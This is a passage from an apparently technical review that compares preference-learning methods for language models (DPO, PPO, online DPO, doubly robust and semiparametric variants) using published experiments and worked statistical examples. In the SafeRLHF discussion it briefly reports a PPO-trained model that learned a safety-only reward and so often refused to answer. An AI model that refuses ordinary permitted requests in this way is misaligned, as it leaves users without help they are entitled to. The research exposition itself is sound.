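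The online policies might only have learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o rates highly. To check, Swamy and colleagues also scored policies without an outside judge, combining fit to the human comparisons with KL from the reference policy. An online round after DPO improved this score as well. Ordinary DPO had therefore not reached the best available score, either because its loss differs from this objective or because training stopped too early.

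The way the online runs label pairs also lets the policy move further than $\beta$ suggests. If the reward model scores two summaries 1 point apart, it predicts that people would choose the lower-scoring one 27% of the time. The online dataset always labels the higher-scoring summary as preferred, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the implicit gap. How far the gap widens depends partly on how long training lasts.

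The online round after DPO also measures distance from the DPO policy instead of the original reference policy. Two exact rounds with the same reward are then equivalent to one round with half the $\beta$. In the earlier example with A and B, a first round at $\beta = 1$ raises B from 20% to 40%, and a second raises it to 65%. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* advises against changing the reference policy this way, because repeated rounds end in a policy that gives only the highest-scoring response. A comparison at equal KL from the supervised model would be cleaner, though the combined score partly addresses this by penalizing KL.

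### Controls

Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even if it already had only one solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The added redundancy did not help much, possibly because the first batch had already provided whatever help was available.

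In another control, they tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. If so, narrower data should shrink the gap. They replaced the human comparisons, which include summaries from many models, with pairs that the supervised model wrote and GPT-4o labelled. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the supervised model reached 58.8%, and DPO followed by online DPO reached 65.2%.

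Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last figure, since an online round still added more than 8 points. The middle figure is just as interesting, because the lead of online DPO from the starting policy fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 once the offline pairs also came from that policy. They find this near-tie unsurprising because the reward model only relabels the same kind of summaries, but it would also be expected if much of the original gap came from coverage. The evidence is suggestive at best, because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results. Coverage could also explain part of the later gain, as the dataset did not represent what the policy wrote after DPO.

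They give several reasons to doubt that poor regularisation explains everything, one being that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This is a weaker control than it sounds, because the runs applied the same formula to log ratios on different responses, and the coverage argument is about that difference.

The online advantage almost disappeared in two variants meant to make judging a summary about as hard as writing one. With two-word summaries, an online round after DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other variant replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden human summary. The online round changed the ROUGE-L score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it to 0.358.

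Swamy and colleagues had predicted both results from their hypothesis of a generation–verification gap. Shi and colleagues instead cite the ROUGE-L result as a case where the policy class is wrong, so online DPO cannot help much. A simpler possible explanation is that the reward model cannot predict overlap with a hidden summary it never receives, so its labels are poor. The reported scores fit all three explanations.

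### A refuted prediction or a failed premise

The summarisation gap is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which requires both methods to fit the same reward function. Here the fits differed before any new responses were sampled. On held-out comparisons, the explicit reward model for the 1.4-billion-parameter network scored 0.593 on the likelihood measure that Swamy and colleagues used, and DPO's implicit reward scored 0.526. For the larger network, the scores were 0.610 and 0.545.

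Swamy and colleagues call their set-up a relatively faithful version of matching classes, since the reward model is the same network with one linear layer in place of the layer that predicts words. The classes still differ despite their equal size, because the policy's log-probability for a summary is a sum of up to 53 terms, each of which has to account for the words that could follow. If a summary is bad because its last sentence contradicts its first, the explicit reward model can detect this once the summary is complete, but the policy's log-probabilities for the individual words have to add up to the right total for every possible ending.

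They also point out that getting from a reward to a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas getting from next-word scores to a policy only requires exponentiating and normalizing the scores. One class can therefore be much harder to learn than the other, even if the two correspond exactly in theory.

Incomplete training is the main rival explanation. A second pass improved DPO by 2.5 points, so the first had not converged, and nobody reported the effect of a third or fourth. In an earlier version of the paper, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the number of human comparisons varied. That is larger than the 6 points above, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A lasting difference between the classes would produce a constant gap, but so could a difference in optimisation. If the gap arose only because DPO needs more comparisons, it should eventually close as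 comparisons are added, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be far too small to show this.

Prediction 1 was a poor practical rule of thumb here, because the same network and comparisons led to clearly different policies. It remains untested as a statement about matching classes. A proper test would use a judge whose score is a sum of log ratios, so that the classes match exactly, and would train ordinary DPO until it stopped improving.

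The closest evidence is the earlier best-of-N result, in which using DPO's implicit reward to choose among the DPO policy's samples improved on the policy's usual output. This gain might mean that the policy was not fully optimized for that reward. But a fully converged policy could show the same gain, because choosing the best of 25 samples also moves further from the reference policy, much as a lower $\beta$ would.

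### Judges with more information

Online methods beat offline ones in several experiments in 2024. Tang and colleagues rejected a series of other explanations for the gap and concluded that feedback on the policy's own responses is inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained, since the reward model had no information about human preferences beyond the original preference data.

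Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that online methods have the advantage when the responses a reward model scores highest lie outside the dataset. This would explain why policies trained with these methods reach a higher estimated reward. But true quality improves only if the reward model is also accurate on unfamiliar responses, which is where over-optimisation usually begins.

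Many other results cannot test prediction 5, because the judge had information that the offline learner lacked:

| Study | Judge of the fresh responses | Information beyond the original comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues, summarisation | Reward model from the same checkpoint and comparisons | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Preference model fitted to the same comparisons | No new human labels |
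| Guo and colleagues | Much larger language model | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-2-large | The true reward | Yes |
| *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, main theorem | Exact preference oracle | Yes |

Experiments with checkable answers belong with the last three. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) compared offline, semi-online and fully online training, where semi-online training updates the sampling policy only occasionally. Some of the tasks had answers that a program can verify, and a verifier supplies correct answers that may not be in any preference dataset. Better results from online training on those tasks would therefore not count against prediction 5.

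The study is more useful on how recently the responses need to have been sampled. A summary of it in the DAIR.AI Academy's *Reinforcement Learning* reports that fully online training may not be necessary, and that updating the sampling policy less often can balance performance against compute. Online DPO also performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others for the same prompt. The summarisation experiments also suggest that sampling need not be fully online, since a single batch of samples drawn before training began was enough to produce the 6-point lead.

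## Estimators that correct for first-stage error or drop the Bradley–Terry model

Developers can use the human labels again when they train the policy, to correct for the reward model's errors. According to prediction 6, this should make the result less sensitive to those errors. Other methods drop the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic formula that the pipeline and DPO share.

### Two chances to be right

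Statisticians developed such corrections for problems like estimating an *average treatment effect*, the difference a treatment makes to the average outcome. Work on missing data by Robins and co-authors in 1994 is an early example. Suppose half of patients have a mild illness and half have a severe one. With a certain drug, 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases recover, so 60% would recover if everyone took it. But if doctors give the drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, only 48% of the patients who take it recover.

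A researcher could estimate the 60% by using a recovery model to predict every patient's chance of recovering with the drug, then averaging the predictions. Alternatively, the researcher could use a treatment model to estimate each patient's chance of being treated and weight each treated patient by one over that chance, so a mild case who took the drug counts as five patients. The combined estimator starts with the recovery model's average prediction and adds the weighted average of that model's errors on treated patients.

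The table shows what each estimator converges to. The wrong recovery model predicts 48% for everyone, and the wrong treatment model assumes that doctors treated half of each group.

| Recovery model | Treatment model | Recovery model alone | Weighting alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong | Right | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Right | Wrong | 60% | 48% | 60% |
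| Wrong | Wrong | 48% | 48% | 48% |

The wrong recovery model is 32 points too low for mild cases and 8 points too high for severe ones. With the right weights, these errors average to 12 points, which is exactly how far the model's overall estimate falls short. If the recovery model is right, its errors average zero in each group, so they average zero overall even with the wrong weights. Statisticians call an estimator *doubly robust* if it converges to the truth when either the outcome model or the weighting model is right.

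If $q$ is the true chance of treatment, $m$ the true chance of recovery with the drug, and hats mark estimates, the combined estimator's bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{q}{\hat q}\Big)\,(\hat m - m)\Big].$$

Each term is a product of two errors, so halving both errors in the last row cuts the bias from 12 points to 3, while the recovery model alone would still be off by 6. Because the product of two small errors is much smaller than either, the combined estimator is also orthogonal to its first step.

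In 2018, Chernozhukov and co-authors extended the approach to first-step models fitted by machine learning. As a precaution, they fit those models on one part of the data and calculate the correction on another. This matters for reward models because a network that has memorised its training comparisons makes no errors on them, so a correction calculated on the same comparisons disappears. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, point out that when language models are ranked using preference probabilities from an automated judge, a plug-in ranking inherits the judge's bias. They add a correction based on observed preferences.

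A similar correction works for a reward gap. Suppose the true gap is 1, so 73.1% of people choose the better response, but the reward model puts the gap at 1.4 and predicts 80.2%. Dividing the error of −0.071 by the slope of the logistic curve at 1.4, which is 0.159, gives an adjustment of −0.448. The corrected gap is 0.952, so the size of the bias falls from 0.4 to about 0.048. Starting from an estimate of 1.2, it falls to about 0.011. Halving the original error therefore cuts the corrected bias to roughly a quarter, consistent with prediction 6.

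### Doubly robust preference optimization

Comparisons give no unbiased estimate of a reward gap, but they can give one of how often a policy beats the reference policy. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use this win rate as the objective. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be two responses from the reference policy, with $Z = 1$ if a person prefers $Y_1$ and $Z = 0$ otherwise. The preference model $\hat g(y,y')$ estimates the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\hat\rho(y)$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the estimated reference probability. The three estimators are

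$$\hat p_{\text{direct}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_1) + \hat g(y,Y_2)\big],$$

$$\hat p_{\text{weighted}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\rho(Y_1)\,Z + \hat\rho(Y_2)\,(1-Z)\big],$$

$$\hat p_{\text{combined}} = \hat p_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\{\hat\rho(Y_1)-\hat\rho(Y_2)\}\,\{Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\}\big],$$

where the averages also run over the prompts and comparisons in the dataset. The direct estimator samples new responses and asks the preference model to judge them. The weighted estimator, known as importance sampling, uses only human labels and gives more weight to responses that the new policy favours. The combined estimator corrects the direct one with the preference model's errors on real comparisons.

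In the earlier example with responses A and B, the reference policy produces B 20% of the time and 73% of people prefer B. A policy that produces B 65% of the time then has a true win rate of 60% against the reference policy, if identical responses count as half a win. If the preference model predicts that 90% of people prefer B, the direct estimate is 68%. If the researcher also believes that the reference policy produces B 30% of the time, the weighted estimate is 48% and the combined estimate is 63%. The combined estimate would be 60% if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy were correct.

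When both models are wrong, the direct estimate has a bias of 0.077, and the correction uses weights whose relevant difference is 41% too small. The remaining bias is the product of these two errors, about 0.031. Halving only the preference model's error would halve this bias, and halving the error in the weights as well would reduce it to a quarter. If the reference probabilities are known exactly, the bias is zero however bad the preference model is. Prediction 6 was too simple here because it covered only errors in the reward model.

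Xu and colleagues then choose the policy that maximises the combined estimate minus the usual KL penalty, a method they call doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). DRPO is close to value maximisation, which DPO only resembles, but it uses the win rate instead of expected reward. Both objectives favour the best response when there is no penalty, but adding one can lead them to different policies because reward is unbounded, while the win rate cannot exceed 100%.

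The correction increases variance. A response that the policy gives half the time but the reference policy only 1% of the time would appear about 20 times in 1,000 pairs. Those labels would largely determine the correction, because each would have a weight of 50, the ratio of the two probabilities. Long responses increase the variance further, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A policy that makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely makes the whole response about 117 times as likely. Xu and colleagues clip large ratios during training, which limits the variance but brings back some of the bias.

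### What the regret bounds compare

Xu and colleagues also derive bounds on how far each method's average reward falls below the best possible. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the error in the estimated reward, $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ the relative error in the reference probabilities, $v$ a measure of the policy class's complexity and $n$ the number of comparisons. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the bounds are:

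| Method | Upper bound on lost reward |
|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\,\varepsilon_r$ |
| PPO-type | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + \varepsilon_r$ |
| DPO-type | $e^{-c/\beta} + \beta^{-1}\sqrt{v/n} + \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ |

Here $c$ is a positive constant. The bounds assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the policy class contains the best policy and that no importance weight exceeds some limit. If both errors are 0.1, they contribute 0.01 to DRPO's bound and 0.1 each to PPO's and DPO's. PPO relies on the reward model's scores and DPO on the reference probabilities, so their bounds contain the corresponding errors in full.

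These are only upper bounds, and DPO's can be far too pessimistic. If B's reward exceeds A's by 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's limiting policy produces B 99.98% of the time with the correct reference probability for B, 20%, and 99.99% of the time with a mistaken value of 30%.

The bound for PPO, like Nika and colleagues' measure, leaves out the KL penalty, and it is small only when $\beta$ is small. It is also less discouraging than it looks, because at a fixed $\beta$ an unrestricted policy's penalised regret is already quadratic in small reward errors. The case for a correction is stronger when the penalty is weak or the errors are large, though a weak penalty also lets the policy move towards responses with large, noisy weights.

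### Reviews, summaries and dialogue

The clearest test of double robustness uses IMDb film reviews. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to continue reviews, had a sentiment classifier label pairs of continuations, and trained a policy on these pairs with DPO. They knew that this policy beat the reference policy 68.1% of the time, so they could measure each estimate's error. To make the preference model wrong, they used random numbers between 0 and 1 in its place. To make the reference policy wrong, they used the language model before fine-tuning.

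Across 500 simulations, the combined estimator's error was much larger when both models were wrong than when either was right, and with both wrong it barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. With both models right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. These results support the double robustness part of prediction 6. They don't show how fast the bias grows with the size of a model's error, because each model was either right or badly wrong.

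The experiments trained policies on TL;DR and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), with GPT-4o as the judge. They tested DRPO with both a Bradley–Terry preference model and a more general one that allows circular preferences. On TL;DR, both versions substantially outperformed PPO and DPO. The Bradley–Terry version's win rates against seven variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%. The reference policy was misspecified here because its developers had trained it on a filtered part of the dataset. DRPO's success is therefore consistent with its bound, although the theory guarantees the right limit only if the preference model is correct.

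On HH, the Bradley–Terry version of DRPO beat PPO 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO, while the general version did best. The 57% is the most relevant figure for prediction 6 because DRPO and PPO used the same reward model. However, DRPO also maximises a win rate instead of a reward and uses a different training procedure. Running DRPO with and without its correction term would show how much of its advantage over PPO comes from the correction.

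### Reducing noise with an auxiliary model

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar correction to the loss used to fit a reward model or a DPO policy. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first fits a flexible auxiliary model that predicts people's choices. It then fits the simpler primary model by minimising

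$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}(\text{compared pairs}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(\text{compared pairs}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(\text{fresh pairs}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$ is the usual loss with human labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the average loss if the auxiliary model supplied the labels. The fresh pairs come from the reference policy. If that policy also produced the compared pairs, the two auxiliary terms cancel on average. In a particular dataset, their difference corrects for having compared an unrepresentative set of pairs.

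The earlier example, in which a model assumes a single probability for two different coins, shows when this helps. If each coin accounts for half the tosses on average, the usual estimate converges to 0.7 with a variance of $0.21/n$. Of this, $0.17/n$ comes from the tosses themselves and $0.04/n$ from random variation in how often each coin is tossed. A perfect auxiliary model removes the second part, which reduces the variance by 19%. If the coins had the same probability, the primary model would be right and the second part would already be zero.

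Ye and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the auxiliary model becomes accurate as the data grow, VRPO reduces the large-sample variance when the primary model is wrong and generally leaves it unchanged when the primary model is right. This is compatible with prediction 5 because the extra information is about which pairs the reference policy produces, not what people prefer, and the mix of pairs affects the limit only when the model is misspecified.

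VRPO does not change that limit, so the coin estimate still converges to 0.7. The VRPO paper's main theorem on policy quality also assumes that the limiting policy has the highest reward in its class, which the paper calls restrictive. That assumption fails in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where accurate comparisons lead DPO to a policy worse than the reference. Their method, AuxDPO, is meant to change the limit.

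On HH, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO builds on a variant of DPO with a different loss function, but that variant did worse than ordinary DPO, so the loss function does not explain the improvement. In the two-stage version, PPO with the corrected reward model beat ordinary PPO 58% to 64% of the time at four sampling temperatures and narrowly lost at temperature zero, winning 48%. For GRPO, the text reports that the corrected version won 52% to 77% of the time, but the label in the results table implies the opposite.

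Variance reduction may not be the main reason for these gains. The researchers say they approximated the fresh-pair term by sampling a pair of responses for each prompt. In the coin example, $k$ fresh draws per observation give a variance of $(0.17 + 0.04/k)/n$, so a single draw adds back all the variance the method removed. The auxiliary model may help in another way, for instance by supplying graded labels on responses that people never compared.

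### Refitting the reward model for the current policy

Another way to use the human labels again is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as a result of fitting a misspecified reward model to one set of responses and using it on another. They reweight each comparison by

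$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

which makes the old comparisons represent pairs from the current policy $\pi$. For the coins, it would turn equal numbers of tosses into an estimate of 0.86, the best single value for a game that uses the first coin 90% of the time. The second stage still trusts the refitted scores, so this is a better-targeted plug-in estimator and not an orthogonal one.

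In a two-dimensional toy problem with a very small reward model, the reweighted version came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model, and repeated. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, using a large reward model as the judge. The win rate against the dataset's summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 71.4% after one refit and 73.6% after two. The method also improved results for three other models on this task. On chatbot data, the gains were only about 2 to 4 points.

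The language-model results provide little evidence about reweighting, however. To limit variance, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted only 1.4% more. They also measured the KL penalty in each round from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method with one refit reached 68.6%. Varying the power from 0.001 to 0.03 produced no clear trend. Weakening PPO's KL penalty improved its results, but not to the level of the full method, so a lower effective $\beta$ probably isn't the whole explanation.

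### When the logistic formula is wrong

The corrections above mostly keep the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the *link*, the function that converts a reward gap into a choice probability, is logistic. The pipeline's first stage and DPO use the same logistic likelihood, so a wrong link affects both, even if their models can represent any set of scores.

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and 10% of labels are reversed by mistake. Ye and colleagues note that earlier studies of noisy labels got their best results on HH by assuming this rate. The recorded labels then favour B over A 80.5% of the time, C over B equally often, and C over A 88.6% of the time. Under the logistic formula, these rates imply reward gaps of 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. No scores can match all three, because the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the first two, which is 2.83.

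The estimated scores therefore depend on which pairs people compare. If they compare A with each of the other responses but never compare B with C, the logistic fit puts B 1.42 above A and C only 0.63 above B, although the true gaps are equal. A policy based on these scores would give B too much probability relative to C, whether developers used the pipeline or DPO. By contrast, if the true link were a logistic curve with a different slope, every gap would change by the same factor and developers could compensate by changing $\beta$.

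### Learning the link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, fits the policy without assuming a particular link. He replaces the fixed $\beta$ with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the policy class contains the best policy within that limit, choices follow

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0\mid x) = \Psi\big(\log\rho_{\pi}(x,y_1) - \log\rho_{\pi}(x,y_0)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is that policy and $\Psi$ is an unknown increasing function. Econometricians call this a *single-index model*, because the prompt and responses affect the choice through only one number. The function $\Psi$ absorbs $\beta$. After training, developers rescale the log ratios until the policy meets the KL limit, which takes only prompts.

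The method requires that different rewards can't produce the same choices through different links. Kallus shows that this holds if each prompt has at least three possible responses and the comparisons are sufficiently varied. In the example with A, B and C, people prefer B to A as often as they prefer C to B, so the reward gap between A and B must equal the gap between B and C, whatever the link is. With only two responses per prompt, a researcher could stretch or compress the gaps and change the link to match. The comparisons must also cover the right pairs, since without comparisons of B and C a researcher couldn't tell that the gaps are equal.

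He proposes three ways to fit the policy:

- The *profiled* version finds the best increasing link for each candidate policy and chooses the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. It converges to the best policy, but Kallus does not prove how fast.
- The *orthogonalised* version estimates the link by regressing the labels on the index, then plugs it into the likelihood. Errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the policy. The likelihood cannot distinguish the index from its negative, so a final check against the labels fixes the sign.
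- The *ranking* version avoids estimating a link. It looks for an index that is higher in comparisons where $y_1$ won than in those where it lost.

Maximising the exact ranking objective is hard for a neural network, so Kallus uses a logistic approximation over pairs of comparisons. If $s_i$ is the difference in log ratios in favour of the preferred response in comparison $i$, the loss is the average of $\log(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)})$ over all $i$ and $j$. This loss is easy to train, but it reintroduces a logistic curve, which the ranking theorem does not cover. The exact version may also need far more data. For one kind of flexible policy class, its error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/12}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for the orthogonalised version. Halving the bound would therefore take about 4,096 times as many comparisons for the exact version and 16 times as many for the orthogonalised one.

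Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, with 1,000 comparisons in each of 1,000 runs, and made the link gradually less logistic. With the most extreme link, simulated people chose the better action 51% of the time when the gap was 0.5 and 99% of the time when it was 2.5. All the methods did well with a logistic link. DPO and the ranking version got worse as the link changed, though the ranking version was somewhat robust to small changes. The profiled version was less accurate overall but nearly unaffected, and the orthogonalised version was best throughout.

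He then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using a reward model to generate choices under the same links. Again, the methods performed similarly when the link was logistic, and DPO deteriorated more than the alternatives as the link moved away from logistic. This time the ranking version was the most stable, and the other two were noisy. The experiment had only four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. It also used artificial links, so it does not show how far real human choices depart from the logistic curve.

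The theory behind these methods instead assumes that the policy class contains the best policy. The methods still assume that every response has a reward. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no link function can explain their choices, but DRPO's win rate is still well defined.

### Stages and labels

The corrected methods do not divide neatly into one-stage and two-stage versions:

| Method | What developers fit before the policy | Human labels in the policy's own loss? |
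|---|---|---|
| Reward-model pipeline | Reward model | No |
| DPO | Nothing, if the reference policy is available | Yes |
| DRPO | Preference model, and the reference policy if unknown | Yes |
| VRPO applied to DPO | Auxiliary preference model | Yes |
| VRPO applied to the pipeline | Auxiliary model, then reward model | No |
| Off-policy reward correction | Reward model, refitted between rounds | No |
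| Kallus's methods | Nothing; two versions estimate the link during training | Yes |

DRPO is a two-stage method, but it uses the human labels in both stages. Ye and colleagues describe VRPO applied to DPO as one-stage optimisation, though it first requires a separate preference model. Kallus's methods are one-stage in the same sense as DPO, but his orthogonalised version still contains a plug-in estimate.

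VRPO and DRPO add preliminary models to DPO and often outperform it, which suggests that having an extra stage is not the pipeline's main weakness. This fits Newey and McFadden's formula, in which the effect of a first-step error depends on how strongly the final equation responds to it, not on the number of steps. These results do not show that two stages are better, because the corrected methods also change the objective, the training responses or the penalty. Ye and colleagues come closest to a controlled test by applying the same correction to both two-stage and end-to-end training, but they compare each corrected method only with its own uncorrected version.

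## Comparisons of complete training pipelines

Developers choose between whole pipelines, but when one trained policy beats another, the cause could be the reward model, the source of the responses, the optimiser, the tuning or the judge. Three well-known papers from 2023 and 2024 compared PPO and DPO. DPO performed better in the first, and PPO in the other two.

### DPO's early wins

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues compared it with PPO on film reviews and summaries. In the film-review task, the more controlled of the two, GPT-2-large had to continue reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the comparisons, always marking the more positive continuation as preferred. The researchers varied how far each method could move from the reference policy and plotted true reward against KL divergence from it. DPO achieved a higher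 reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

DPO even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores, so errors in a reward model cannot explain the result. If a policy exactly maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty, no other policy of the same class with the same KL can have a higher reward. Since both methods trained the same network, PPO must have fallen short of its optimum. Rafailov and colleagues also tried normalising the rewards and tuning PPO further, so default settings were not the only problem.

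For summaries of Reddit posts, both methods started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, an open language model. With each method at its best sampling temperature, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. The researchers had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

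People also compared the two methods' summaries directly and chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the 95% interval is about 52% to 64% at best, since some responses concerned the same summaries. GPT-4's ranking reversed with the wording of the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt also asked about conciseness, but 47% when it did not.

The paper's dialogue results are weaker evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but could not get it to outperform an untuned base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

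### A better-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed DRPO, argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that earlier studies had not achieved PPO's best performance. They normalised PPO's estimates of how much better each response was than expected, used large batches, and slowly updated the reference policy towards the trained one, which also weakens the KL penalty.

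They tested dialogue by training Llama 2 7B on HH's 170,000 comparisons. A separate reward model, which played no part in training, gave these average scores:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| DPO-Iter | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

DPO-Iter runs online DPO in rounds, using a learned reward model to label the policy's own responses. It closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, so much of PPO's lead on this measure may come from fresh responses and the reward model's labels. The three tuning changes to PPO account for little of that lead here, because PPO scored 0.706 without them.

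With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won against DPO on 42 of 100 prompts, lost on 30 and tied on 28. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%, but they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of individual cases.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for PPO's advantage. They prove that every policy the PPO pipeline can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are ones the pipeline cannot reach. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives one response zero probability, so PPO can never produce it, while DPO can produce it 90% of the time. A language model gives every response some probability, so the example does not apply to it directly.

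Many fits can be equally good, so the practical concern is which one training will find. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23% even though it appeared in no comparison, whereas PPO kept responses missing from the comparisons unlikely.

### An unequal comparison on safety

The same paper's results on SafeRLHF show how easily the data can differ between methods. This dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They then removed some kinds of pairs. Scoring models released with the dataset judged the results, with helpfulness measured relative to an existing model:

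| Comparisons used | DPO: safe answers | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe answers | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Without pairs of unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Also without pairs of safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

PPO is clearly better in the first two rows. This is true in the first row even though PPO's starting model lacked the extra fine-tuning on safe answers that DPO's had received. In the third row, DPO is better on both measures.

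The paper's main results for Llama 2 compare DPO trained on filtered data (third row) with PPO trained on all the data (first row). Filtering made DPO safer but less helpful, which partly explains PPO's large lead in helpfulness.

PPO's collapse in the third row fits prediction 3. Without pairs of safe answers, the comparisons contain almost no information about helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model then learned only about safety, and refusing to answer is always a safe choice. PPO optimised that incomplete reward and often refused.

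The table is less useful for testing whether, as prediction 4 suggests, DPO is unusually sensitive to the choice of pairs. DPO's safety rate varied by 24 percentage points and PPO's by 7, but PPO's helpfulness varied more than DPO's. Filtering changed what the labels measured as well as how often each pair appeared.

### The same network and the same comparisons

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-matched comparison of the two methods. It initialises both the policies and the reward models from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. For each of five datasets, both methods use the same preference comparisons, 60,908 in each of four datasets and 20,465 in the fifth. The table gives the average score over six groups of benchmarks, which cover skills such as reasoning, coding, safety and following instructions. Before preference training, the model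 scored 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. PPO also scored higher on Llama 3 8B, by 64.9 to 64.1, with UltraFeedback and a reward model the same size as the policy.

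PPO and DPO differed more in some categories and datasets than they did on average. PPO's mean lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 12 points higher; on the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. In coding, PPO's lead of 2.9 points came mostly from StackExchange and Nectar, where DPO made the model worse than it was before preference training. DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness.

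A lead of 0.7 points is also small compared with other sources of variation. In a separate test of training speed, Ivison and colleagues report 61.7 instead of 62.2 for the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback, so repeating a run or its evaluation may change the average by half a point. Generating responses in larger batches cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12, but the policy then learned from some slightly outdated responses. The score fell to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

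Similar networks trained on the same comparisons gave policies of similar overall quality, which is some support for prediction 1. The test is not strict, because the reward and policy classes match only roughly and only PPO learned from fresh responses. The researchers also chose $\beta = 0.01$ for DPO and $0.05$ for PPO after separate pilot searches, so the policies may have moved different distances from the reference policy.

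### How much the data mattered

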